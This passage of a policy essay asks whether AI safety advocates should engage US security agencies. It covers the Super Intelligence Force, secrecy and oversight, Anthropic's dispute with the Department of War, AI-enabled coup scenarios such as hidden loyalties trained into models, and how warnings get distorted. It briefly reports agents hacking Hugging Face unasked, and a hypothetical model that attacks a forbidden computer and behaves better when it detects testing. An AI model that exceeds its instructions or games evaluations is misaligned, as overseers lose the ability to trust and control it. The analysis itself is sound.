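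Advocacy does not seem to have been the main cause of that change. Leicht had acknowledged that an outside shock could overcome the obstacles, and the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos was such a shock. A government would have had to respond to it whatever safety advocates had said two years earlier. Advocates may have had more influence on the form of the response. Officials who were used to hearing AI described as a contest with China could easily decide that the NSA, rather than CAISI, should run technical tests of dangerous capabilities.

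### Being first in 2026

Jay Clayton, who leads the Super Intelligence Force, gave the official version of the argument when he said that "the risk of not being first is high." According to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026), he reasoned that coming second would increase the risks, particularly from adversaries, and that being first would help the United States address them. This is close to Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead makes safety possible.

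Clayton has said less about how the United States would use its lead. In a September interview, he called AI "a national security issue" and rejected a pause, arguing that other countries would carry on, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He promised to promote safety along with the technology, as the government had done with aviation. But regulators can ground an aircraft after a crash, and the administration has not said what would make it slow down AI development, or how far ahead the country would have to be first. Trump has argued that a slowdown could give Chinese companies an advantage. The safety argument for having a lead fails if no lead is long enough to allow a slowdown.

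Officials who talk about winning can evidently do safety work too. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race* reports that after the Force's first meeting, Clayton named Russia, Iran and North Korea as competitors as well as China, and said "We need to stay ahead of them". It also describes plans for a study of AI risks that will draw on Nobel laureates, and committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The Force has since persuaded leading companies to set dates for outside audits of their models.

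Some supporters of the Force want it to focus on the race. On 2 December RealClearPolitics listed an article by Frances Townsend, once George W. Bush's homeland security adviser, under the headline *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (2026). A headline is weak evidence of policy, but it indicates how people who follow national security may judge Clayton's work. If they judge it by whether America is ahead, they would see a recommendation to slow down as a failure.

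Whether a national security frame speeds up an arms race also depends on China's behaviour. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", which agrees with Andrew Lohn's testimony to Congress in April. Hostile language has not prevented all cooperation either. According to Cybernews, Trump said on 29 September that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, yet they discussed it when they met in November.

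### Whether there would be a race anyway

People who favour more engagement can fairly reply that the agencies did not start this race. American companies compete with one another for customers, staff and investors. Private money pays for their progress, as Leicht himself stressed, so nobody needed to invoke China to get frontier models built. Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to catch up. The companies would keep training larger models even if officials stopped talking about national security.

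Even if security officials do not create the race, they could still make it harder to stop. When a government delays a commercial product, as the Commerce Department did with Fable 5 in June, the cost is mostly money. But once officials have told the public that national survival depends on being first, delaying even an unsafe model looks like surrender. A security frame can also lead governments to treat a rival's progress in ordinary commercial AI as a reason for military preparations. In the race model, companies would compete with or without this frame, but the frame would increase enmity, and the leader would then choose less safety.

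The danger also depends on what the agencies do. Helping a company protect its model weights preserves its lead and reveals little that China didn't already assume. An accurate estimate of Chinese progress could prevent another false alarm like the missile gap, as long as analysts can report that China is behind without losing influence or funding. An order to be first is more dangerous because it gives officials a reason to oppose any delay and signals to Beijing that Washington is seeking dominance.

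Clayton could reduce this danger in the report he owes the president around February 2027. He could state which test results or incidents would justify slowing down, who would decide, and how much of its lead the United States would be willing to give up.

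## Secrecy, military adoption and concentrated power

Some objections to involving the agencies more would stand even if the United States had no rival. Officials who work in secret may not find out when they are wrong. Armed forces that want AI quickly may accept weak evidence that it is safe. And the few people who control the strongest models could turn them against the public.

### How secrecy protects mistakes

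In 2001 the NSA began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk to look for links to terrorists. A secret court approved the programme from 2006, and the intelligence committees in Congress knew about it. Most other people learned of it in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked a court order to the press. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In 2015, less than two years after the leak, an appeals court held that the law did not authorise the programme, and Congress ended it. Secrecy had delayed this correction by about twelve years.

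A mistake in a classified AI test could persist in the same way, because few of the people who might notice it can see the test. It would reach a court only if someone harmed by a resulting decision knew enough to sue. In *Locked Down*, an essay from the summer of 2026, Leicht expects this secrecy to reinforce itself, because intelligence agencies will argue that only they have the knowledge and secure buildings to handle AI policy, and outsiders will be unable to test the claim.

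Some people outside the agencies can still see secret work. About 40 of the 535 members of Congress sit on the House and Senate intelligence committees, and the armed services committees oversee the Department of War. These committees can question officials in private and influence budgets. But they depend on what the agencies tell them, and the president may inform only eight congressional leaders about the most sensitive covert operations. A senator who doubts the results of a classified AI test can't simply ask a university engineer to check them.

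Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside each department, can demand documents and interview staff. They are good at establishing whether officials followed the rules, but they find it harder to judge whether a test measures the right thing, and few of their auditors are likely to have worked with a frontier model. Their independence is also limited. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, including the Defense Department's. The defense secretary can also stop that department's inspector general from investigating certain intelligence and military matters, though he must then tell Congress.

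Judges can be just as unsure of themselves. When a federal appeals court heard Anthropic's case against the Department of War in May 2026, Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. She and a colleague questioned whether the court could second-guess Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's view of the risk.

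Defenders of classification can point out that the board that criticised the phone programme had access to secret material. Reviewers with clearances, technical staff and a right to publish their conclusions can correct a secret agency without exposing its sources. This is a good answer, but the government has not set up such reviewers for AI, and Executive Order 14409 created none for the NSA's tests. The board examined the phone programme only after the leak, and it lost its quorum in January 2025, when Trump removed its three Democratic members.

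### What counts as proof of safety

An agency that tests an AI system may also want to use it. A commander who has watched a model sort intelligence reports in minutes will want it immediately, and the model may be outdated before a thorough safety assessment is finished. An official under pressure to deliver may therefore accept the supplier's scores on general benchmarks, and soldiers would then discover the system's failures while relying on it. Independent testers can help prevent this, but in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon office that checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions to cut its staff by about half.

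In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) describe a less obvious way of lowering the standard, which they call "safety revisionism". Both work at the AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies. They argue that AI developers and AI safety groups have taken terms from safety engineering and changed their meanings. An official who knows the old meanings may then approve a system without realising that nobody has assessed it by the old standards.

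| Term | Meaning in safety engineering | Meaning in AI, on their account |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keeping a system from harming people or its surroundings in a particular use | Making a model follow human intentions, or keeping its abilities from spreading |
| Safety case | An argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one application in a defined setting | A way to set targets, or a claim that a model will not cause a catastrophe |
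| Red-teaming | A staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a real one | Prompting a model until it produces something harmful, then adjusting its safeguards |

The underlying dispute is over who decides how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. Starr thought technical experts should measure a risk and society, through its representatives, should decide how much to tolerate. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year for every million people, close to the risks of everyday life. Engineers can check a design against a limit like that. Some industrial standards also set permitted failure rates for protective systems. At the lowest of four levels, a system may fail up to one time in ten when needed, and at the highest, no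 more than one time in 10,000. An AI company's assurance that its model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" includes no such number, and the company chose the wording itself.

The Pentagon has long had stricter rules. MIL-STD-882, its standard for system safety, requires engineers to grade each hazard by severity and likelihood, eliminate hazards where possible and otherwise reduce them. A single death counts as "catastrophic", a far lower bar than in debates about AI, and a hazard that could cause one never rates below medium risk unless the engineers remove it. Senior officials must formally sign off on the highest risks. If software could kill someone with nobody able to intervene, engineers must analyse its design and code as well as test it. Nobody can yet do that properly for a frontier model, because its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers.

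If applied in full, the standard would therefore keep today's models from controlling weapons by themselves. The standard shows that defence bodies can be stricter than AI companies, and sometimes they have been. In 1985, after spending about $1.8 billion on the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, the Pentagon cancelled it because it performed badly in realistic tests. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves quote the Navy's chief information officer, who warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and advised against using them in operations.

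But the standard is optional, and officials can adapt it to each programme. Software that only advises a person gets less scrutiny than software that acts alone, so a model that recommends targets could avoid the toughest checks even if tired officers approve nearly everything it suggests. Khlaaf and Myers West also criticise Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group meant to work out how to evaluate generative AI. It assessed general capabilities instead of using established safety methods, and its successor was a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

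Their argument is less convincing about loss of control. They treat fears about what a model might do on its own as speculative, and describe AI as a support tool rather than a weapon. But in July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Traditional safety engineering starts from a defined use, so it can easily miss an agent that departs from that use. A military buyer would need the traditional tests and some of the newer ones.

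They also blame talk of existential risk for speeding up military adoption. But the company best known for such talk refused in 2026 to let the military use its models in fully autonomous weapons, partly because it thought the models were too unreliable.

### Anthropic against the Department of War

Anthropic was willing to work with the military. Intelligence and defence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the relationship broke down.

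In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on military use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". The company already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It agreed to give up most of its remaining limits, but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both bans were only contract terms. Anthropic could not see how the military was using Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the bans.

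Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave different reasons for each. He said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons, and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI allows forms of it that existing law was not written to address. He also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

The department's main reason was Hegseth's principle that the law and the commander-in-chief, not a company, should limit what the armed forces do. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, also raised a practical concern. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception, which an officer facing a missile attack could hardly do. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. RedState's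 *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), drawing on press reports, identifies the operation as the capture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Amodei that Amodei's concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers had never raised them. Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant to keep compromised products out of government systems. That would treat Claude as dangerous to national security, yet he might instead treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply it without the limits.

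Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed on classified use with xAI, Google and six other technology companies.

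Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and they reached opposite results:

| | Section 3252 of the defence code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Court and date | Federal district court in San Francisco, 27 August | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
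| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, two judges to one |

Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair process. She also examined the technical argument, made in a four-page memo by Michael, that Anthropic could alter or disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it could not reach a model once the military had installed it. The government did not rebut this evidence, and the department gave up Michael's claim. Lin also noted that Hegseth's letters informing Congress did not describe what milder measures he had considered.

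The appeals court considered the narrower question of whether Anthropic engages in manipulation by deliberately training Claude to refuse certain tasks. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that it does, whatever the motive. He took the word "manipulation" in its plain sense and saw no requirement of malice, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judges had "no reason to doubt" that the company's intentions were noble, myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the act did require malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

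Katsas and Rao relied partly on an episode in which Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at a government agency. Lin described what seems to be the same episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as a minor problem that Anthropic helped to fix, and said the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version. The appeals court also knew that the government had abandoned the claim about altering installed models. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority considered it enough that Anthropic had trained Claude and could in theory supply updates.

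In December 2026 the Pentagon could therefore still remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The appeals ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had, since 2018, reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive. There was no public sign of a decision by early December.

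### What the dispute reveals about the agencies

A supplier had told the department that its product was not reliable enough for a lethal use. An official following the department's own safety standard would have wanted to know how often it failed and under what conditions. By Lin's account, Hegseth responded with a deadline, and his department wrote its risk assessment after he had announced the result. This is evidence against relying on the department's current leaders to protect safety. Seventeen former security officials, including former Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines, told the appeals court that the ruling could discourage developers from building safeguards at all. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their complaint that "any safeguard DOD dislikes" could lead to a designation.

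It is weaker evidence about what the department would do with Claude. The facts Lin sets out do not include a plan to use Claude for autonomous killing or mass surveillance. The department also tests each new Claude model, without Anthropic's supervision, before approving it for operations. And the department had a real problem with its supplier, because people can die if a model refuses an order at the wrong moment. Lawfare accepted that Claude raised "concerning vendor reliability issues" but argued that the designation had serious legal defects. The department could have dealt with the problem by buying from another supplier, as Lin said it was free to do.

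The case is also weak evidence about other agencies. Lin cites press reports that the NSA had begun using Anthropic's Mythos by about April, while the Pentagon was removing the company's products. An agency that thought Anthropic might sabotage its models would be unlikely to start using one.

Anthropic had not seen the documents behind the designation until it sued. In open court, its engineers could answer Michael's technical claim, and the government dropped the claim. If a similar claim had stayed in a classified file, the government might still be basing policy on it.

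Public argument has not settled what Anthropic's terms forbid. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael told CNBC on 20 November that they forbade "battlefield management applications" and "weapons development". RedState, whose article is sympathetic to the Pentagon, reports that Anthropic allows weapons development. Either Michael was describing terms that do not appear in Lin's account, or he was exaggerating.

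### When a few people control the strongest models

Mass surveillance is the nearer danger, because it needs no new weapon and perhaps no new law. Federal agencies have bought Americans' location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, but in the past they had too few analysts to follow everyone in it. A model could combine such data with purchase records and social media posts to build a profile of each person at little cost. If Amodei is right that the law has not caught up with AI, a promise to use Claude only for lawful purposes would not prevent such profiling.

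A small group might also use AI to seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined this possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which the research group Forethought published in 2025. People who try to take over a country have always needed the help of many others, some of whom may refuse. In August 1991 Soviet troops did not storm the Russian parliament for the men who had tried to depose Mikhail Gorbachev, and the coup collapsed within days. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove that obstacle. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which this could happen:

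- A head of government could replace people with AI systems that obey him personally, even when he breaks the law.
- Someone who helps to train a model could give it a hidden loyalty, which it would carry into every office that used it.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning or designing weapons.

Secrecy would make each of these easier, since fewer people could notice what was going on. The Forethought researchers want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, independent experts to check models for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to have access to the strongest systems. The appeals court's ruling makes refusal training riskier for a company that sells to the Pentagon. If training a model to refuse certain tasks is manipulation, a hostile secretary could try to use the same argument against a model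 trained to refuse illegal orders.

No coup has yet depended on AI, and today's models can't replace an army. A group that used them to seize the White House would still face state governments, courts and millions of people with AI of their own. The scenario becomes more plausible if armed forces automate heavily, and by then it may be too late to write the rules. Limits on which orders military AI will obey have little downside now, which is a reason to adopt them even if the danger is remote.

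Leicht worries more about the public gradually losing control. Early in 2025 he warned that people were making a security takeover of AI more likely by predicting it, but in *Locked Down* he predicts one himself and calls his attitude "optimistic fatalism". He expects that once the NSA has early access to models, it will see something worrying in one and let the review drag on. He thinks few people will object to each restriction because it will respond to a real risk, and that part of it will usually remain after the scare has passed.

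He therefore wants security measures that spread power. He wants civilian agencies such as CAISI to keep a share of the work, because Congress can oversee them more easily. He would protect whistleblowers and create a body like the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes and can demand evidence but does not regulate airlines. He urges Congress to pass a modest law soon, and favours the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte that would give outside evaluators a formal role. If Congress waits for a disaster, it may hurriedly give the executive more power, as it did with the PATRIOT Act in 2001.

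Leicht's most original suggestion is that private evaluators should become so good at testing AI that the government has no excuse for doing all the testing in secret. This could work for much of the testing, but not for testing against attacks that only the NSA knows about. The evaluators would also need access to the models, which developers and officials can refuse. Leicht admits that a determined government could get around any of his proposals.

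### Power without a mandate

Keeping the agencies out would leave a great deal of power with AI companies, whose executives are unelected. Anthropic decides which organisations may use Mythos 5, and OpenAI decides how much risk to run when it tests its agents. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI developers have in effect been deciding how many deaths are acceptable. Davidson and his co-authors worry about company leaders as well as presidents, because the people who train a model are best placed to build a secret loyalty into it.

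Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" is therefore partly justified, though he exaggerated Anthropic's power. He had said that the department had many other suppliers. One company's refusal could not block any military activity, and it did not protect Americans from surveillance with someone else's model. Customers can leave a company, courts can hear claims against it, and the government can restrict its products within days. A security agency, unlike a company, answers to an elected president, but few outsiders can see what it does or go elsewhere if they dislike it.

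Congress is a suitable body to decide on the two uses that Anthropic refused. It could set how much human control a lethal weapon needs, and whether agencies may use AI to analyse bulk data they have bought on Americans. Those limits would apply to every supplier and remain in force after a change of chief executive. They would also spare the Pentagon from negotiating with a company and Anthropic from relying on a contract it had no way to enforce.

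## Whether warnings about AI are distorted in security institutions

Researchers who warn officials about AI usually claim that advanced AI will be very powerful and that its developers may be unable to control it. Security officials may remember only the first claim and hurry to get the technology before a rival does. The LessWrong contributor who asked about the US military had a similar fear. If officials do react this way, warning the agencies could do more harm than not warning them.

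### From a test result to a budget request

Imagine that a researcher at an AI company is testing a new model's hacking ability. It breaks into 18 of 20 practice networks. In three of 60 runs it also attacks a computer that she had told it to leave alone. She reports this to the government, and three officials in turn pass it on:

| Writer | What they write | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | The model got into 18 of 20 networks. In three of 60 runs it attacked a forbidden computer. We don't know why, and the true rate may be higher, because it behaves better when it seems to notice a test. | Nothing important |
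| Intelligence analyst | An American model can break into most networks. It exceeds its instructions about 5% of the time. Chinese developers are about six months behind. | The unknown cause, and the reason to think 5% is too low |
| Aide writing a leader's one-page brief | AI can now break into most networks. China may be able to do the same within six months. Some reliability problems remain. | What the "reliability problems" are |
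| Budget official | We request $300 million to put AI hacking tools into service before China does. | Any mention of control |

Everyone in this example has a sensible reason for the changes they make, and nobody lies. The analyst's readers want to know about foreign countries, so he adds China, which the researcher never mentioned. The aide has only one page, and the leader can't do much about a fault that nobody understands. The budget official has to ask for something that money can buy, which includes hacking tools but not a fix for the fault, because none exists yet.

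If the researcher's report had gone first to an office that tests models, the budget request might have been for a laboratory to study the fault. Civilian departments also shorten reports, but they are less likely to add mention of a foreign rival.

### Karnofsky on power and caution

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, described the same problem in a 2023 essay, *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*. In his example, you want to convince a friend that AI could be dangerous. You first explain how powerful it could be, because otherwise the danger makes no sense. Your friend understands AI's power first, decides that the right people must build it before the wrong people do, and rushes to help them.

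Karnofsky called this way of thinking the "competition frame" and contrasted it with the "caution frame", in which everyone could lose if developers make a mistake. Competition is easier to understand, so he thought it risky to tell people that AI will be powerful without also explaining why it may be hard to control. He preferred messages that include the danger, such as that a misaligned AI would threaten all humans, whichever country built it, or that an AI system might deceive its testers, so good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of safety. By this reasoning, the researcher in the example should have begun her report with the forbidden computer and mentioned the 18 networks later.

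His essay argues from experience and common sense, with no data on what listeners remember. Officials may also understand both claims and still choose to race. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If "alignment" has its usual AI meaning there, Pentagon officials had heard the warning about control and decided that delay was worse. A clearer explanation might not have changed their minds, because their disagreement was about the size of the risks.

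### Two biological weapons programmes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named a related danger, the attention hazard, in *Information Hazards* (2011). It exists when drawing attention to an idea increases risk, even if the idea is already public. An attacker has many methods to choose from and doesn't know which would work best, so defenders who keep talking about one of them do part of the attacker's search.

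The most direct evidence that warnings can draw an adversary's attention to a weapon comes from al-Qaeda. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, one of its leaders, wrote a memo about chemical and biological weapons. A Wall Street Journal reporter later found it on a computer in Kabul. Zawahiri wrote that "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly expressing concern about how easily people could make them. In 1997, for example, Defense Secretary William Cohen had held up a bag of sugar on television to show how little anthrax it would take to kill half of Washington, though there is no evidence that Zawahiri had this in mind.

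Al-Qaeda then recruited a Pakistani microbiologist and set up a laboratory near Kandahar. It apparently never obtained a deadly strain of anthrax, and the American invasion of Afghanistan in 2001 ended the work. The memo is good evidence that a warning can give someone an idea. It is weaker evidence about how American officials would respond to one, because Zawahiri was already looking for ways to kill people, whereas the officials would be trying to prevent harm. However, the Pentagon has laboratories and a very large budget, so it would be better able to use such an idea than al-Qaeda, which lacked the skill.

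The Soviet Union had the resources that al-Qaeda lacked. It had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and it greatly expanded the work after signing the 1972 treaty that banned them. It hid much of this work in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In the history *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe how the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded Soviet leaders that genetic engineering could produce new weapons. Soviet genetics had fallen far behind under Stalin, and military money offered a way to catch up. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, later recalled that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were secretly breaking the ban too.

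This case is weak evidence for an attention hazard, because the programme was decades old and no foreign warning started it. It better illustrates how a security institution responds when someone describes a technology as powerful. Soviet leaders were ready to believe in the new weapons and to believe that their rival was cheating, so the treaty did not restrain them. But Ovchinnikov was promoting weapons, while AI researchers who brief the Pentagon about loss of control are trying to prevent a disaster, so the Soviet case provides little evidence of what happens to a sincere warning.

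### What security practitioners believe

A survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, suggests that many officials worry about controlling AI. Few would if they remembered only that AI is powerful. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the survey answers of 111 people, given between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these people, 87% had worked for the US government, typically for about ten years.

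The sample was not representative. The institute invited 350 people found through professional contacts and participants' suggestions, and it accepts that people who already consider AI important are probably over-represented. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, partnered on and supported the project.

When participants ranked the three greatest AI threats to national security, 72% included misuse by adversaries and 51% included automated disinformation. Security flaws in AI systems and people gradually ceding agency to AI tied for third at 39% each. Of these four answers, the last is the closest to loss of control, though it describes people slowly giving up control rather than a system escaping it.

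Participants gave more alarming answers when the researchers asked directly about control. The median participant saw a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. About a quarter of participants saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050.

Participants agreed most about nuclear weapons. Nearly all (96%) said humans should make any decision to use them, and 89% opposed letting AI control nuclear command and communication systems by itself. Of the 42 participants in a separate section on nuclear weapons, half thought the risks of adding AI to those systems outweighed the benefits, and only 21% were positive. They feared an accident more than an attack. When naming their top three risks, 62% included faulty AI recommendations and 62% included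 officers trusting AI too much under time pressure.

So these practitioners do think about control, and those who answered the nuclear questions worried mostly about their own side's machines. In the report's foreword, Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive, and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, argue that the main problem is the gap between what practitioners believe and what their institutions do. Participants said that no mechanism exists for acting on a sign of lost control, so an official who understands a warning may still have nobody to send it to.

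People outside government distort findings too. The institute wants officials to take AI risk seriously, and its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), made concern look more widespread than the survey had found. The release says that 33% of participants "expected" AI to escape human control within ten years, but 33% was the median probability, not the share of people who expected it to happen. The release also says that a majority of national security experts put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate. That majority was 61% of the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions, or about 34 of the 111 participants.

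### How sure officials are

A warning can also go wrong if officials treat an uncertain claim as settled. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, studied how well security officials judge uncertainty. He analysed more than 60,000 judgements by nearly 2,000 officials from over 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials were studying at military colleges, including the US National War College, according to ScienceBlog.

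Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) found that when officials thought a statement had a 90% chance of being true, it was true only about 60% of the time. They were especially prone to false positives, which means accepting false statements as true.

In the hypothetical brief, a leader with these habits might read that China "may" catch up within six months and start planning as if it will. But overconfidence might also make another official just as sure that China is years behind, or that engineers will easily fix the model's fault. Friedman also found that the officials' biases are common among the general public, so his study is a reason to distrust confident predictions from any department, but not a reason to prefer a civilian one.

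### Talk of enemies and talk of risks

Departments also differ in the language they use for danger. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) examined 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organisations and the press. They use securitisation theory, but distinguish talk of threats from talk of risks. The first identifies an enemy and calls for urgent, exceptional action, while the second describes conditions that could lead to harm and calls for precautions, such as monitoring and safety margins.

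The researchers labelled passages by subject and counted how often two labels appeared together:

| Label | Together with "regulation" | Together with "militarization" |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 66 | 27 |
| Catastrophic | 19 | 0 |
| Threat | 7 | 11 |
| Adversary | 1 | 18 |

Mentions of adversaries overlapped with military matters far more often than with regulation. The labels for catastrophe and military matters never appeared together, as one would expect if military discussion of AI paid little attention to catastrophic accidents.

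Within government, a body's structure and mandate seemed to influence how it described AI. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mostly used the language of risk, though it also presented AI as a matter of national security. One State Department statement used neither the language of risk nor that of security, and treated AI as an ordinary policy subject. A warning about AI could therefore be rewritten as a warning about an enemy simply because it reached a department that normally writes about enemies.

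Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that managing AI as a risk leads to more lasting and cooperative policy. Their word counts can't establish that, because the counts measure what people wrote, not what governments then did. The sample is small, and the counts in the table combine officials' texts with those of scientists and journalists. The texts also predate the second Trump administration's AI policies.

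### Renaming AI

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". He was already using the term by 23 September, when *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) explained it.

The order's purpose section, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints in full, praises the technology's "transformative capabilities" and "limitless opportunities" but does not mention any danger. The newspaper describes the name change as an attempt to improve AI's image at a time when 71% of people in one poll wanted stricter limits on the technology. The new name suggests to officials that AI is powerful but does not indicate whether anyone can control it.

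It also causes confusion, because researchers already use "superintelligence" for a future AI far more capable than people. The order gives "Super Intelligence" the same meaning as "artificial intelligence" in existing law, as Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains, so it covers even simple prediction software. Suppose an analyst summarises a paper arguing that today's AI is manageable but superintelligence may not be. Under the order, the analyst would use nearly the same term for both. A reader who has used "SI" for years without trouble might dismiss the warning, and another might think the paper describes today's software as uncontrollable.

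The order may have little practical effect. It does not change any statute, and analysts can still write "a system far more capable than people" when they mean that. On the day Trump signed it, leading companies signed the White House accord that later produced deadlines for monitoring their models' alignment, so the new name did not stop officials from working on control. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition. That definition is due in late November and could separate the two meanings.

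### The encryption warning of 2 December

Two months later, security agencies had to explain a real AI danger to the public without revealing much about it. American AI companies had told the government of discoveries that weakened some forms of encryption, the mathematical scrambling that keeps messages and bank records private. On 2 December the NSA announced that these discoveries, together with concerns about quantum computers, posed a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. Quantum computers are experimental machines that could eventually break much of today's encryption.

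On the same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a calmer joint statement, concluding that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. Someone who saw only one of the two announcements might have panicked or done nothing, depending on which one it was.

The two statements are compatible. A threat can be significant because it will grow, and the NSA's phrase covered quantum computers as well as AI. The joint statement also leaves more room for danger than it seems to, because a threat that isn't widespread could still be immediate for a few systems. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* points out that the agencies did not say which kinds of encryption the discoveries affected. Outsiders therefore could not check. Matthew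 Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, called the matter "a big deal" after a briefing, but said he couldn't yet give all the details. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that outside experts did not think the announcements meant current encryption was broken.

The NSA also described part of the danger as a threat from "adversaries," warning that they were already collecting encrypted information to read once they could break it. CBS News notes that American intelligence agencies do this too.

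Still, this warning was distorted less than the one in the hypothetical example. The agencies published their estimate of how urgent the danger was and told people to move to newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers and to isolate government systems that nobody can upgrade quickly. This advice is useful even if the discoveries turn out to be minor. But the agencies had an easier task than someone warning about loss of control, because better encryption already exists and the government had been promoting it for years. Nobody can yet offer officials a similar replacement for a model that doesn't follow instructions.

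### Keeping the whole warning

People who favour more engagement reply that these distortions are manageable. Friedman found that two minutes of training significantly improved officials' judgements. Such training could help a leader interpret "may" as intended, but it would not give aides more space to summarise a warning or budget officials more options for what to buy.

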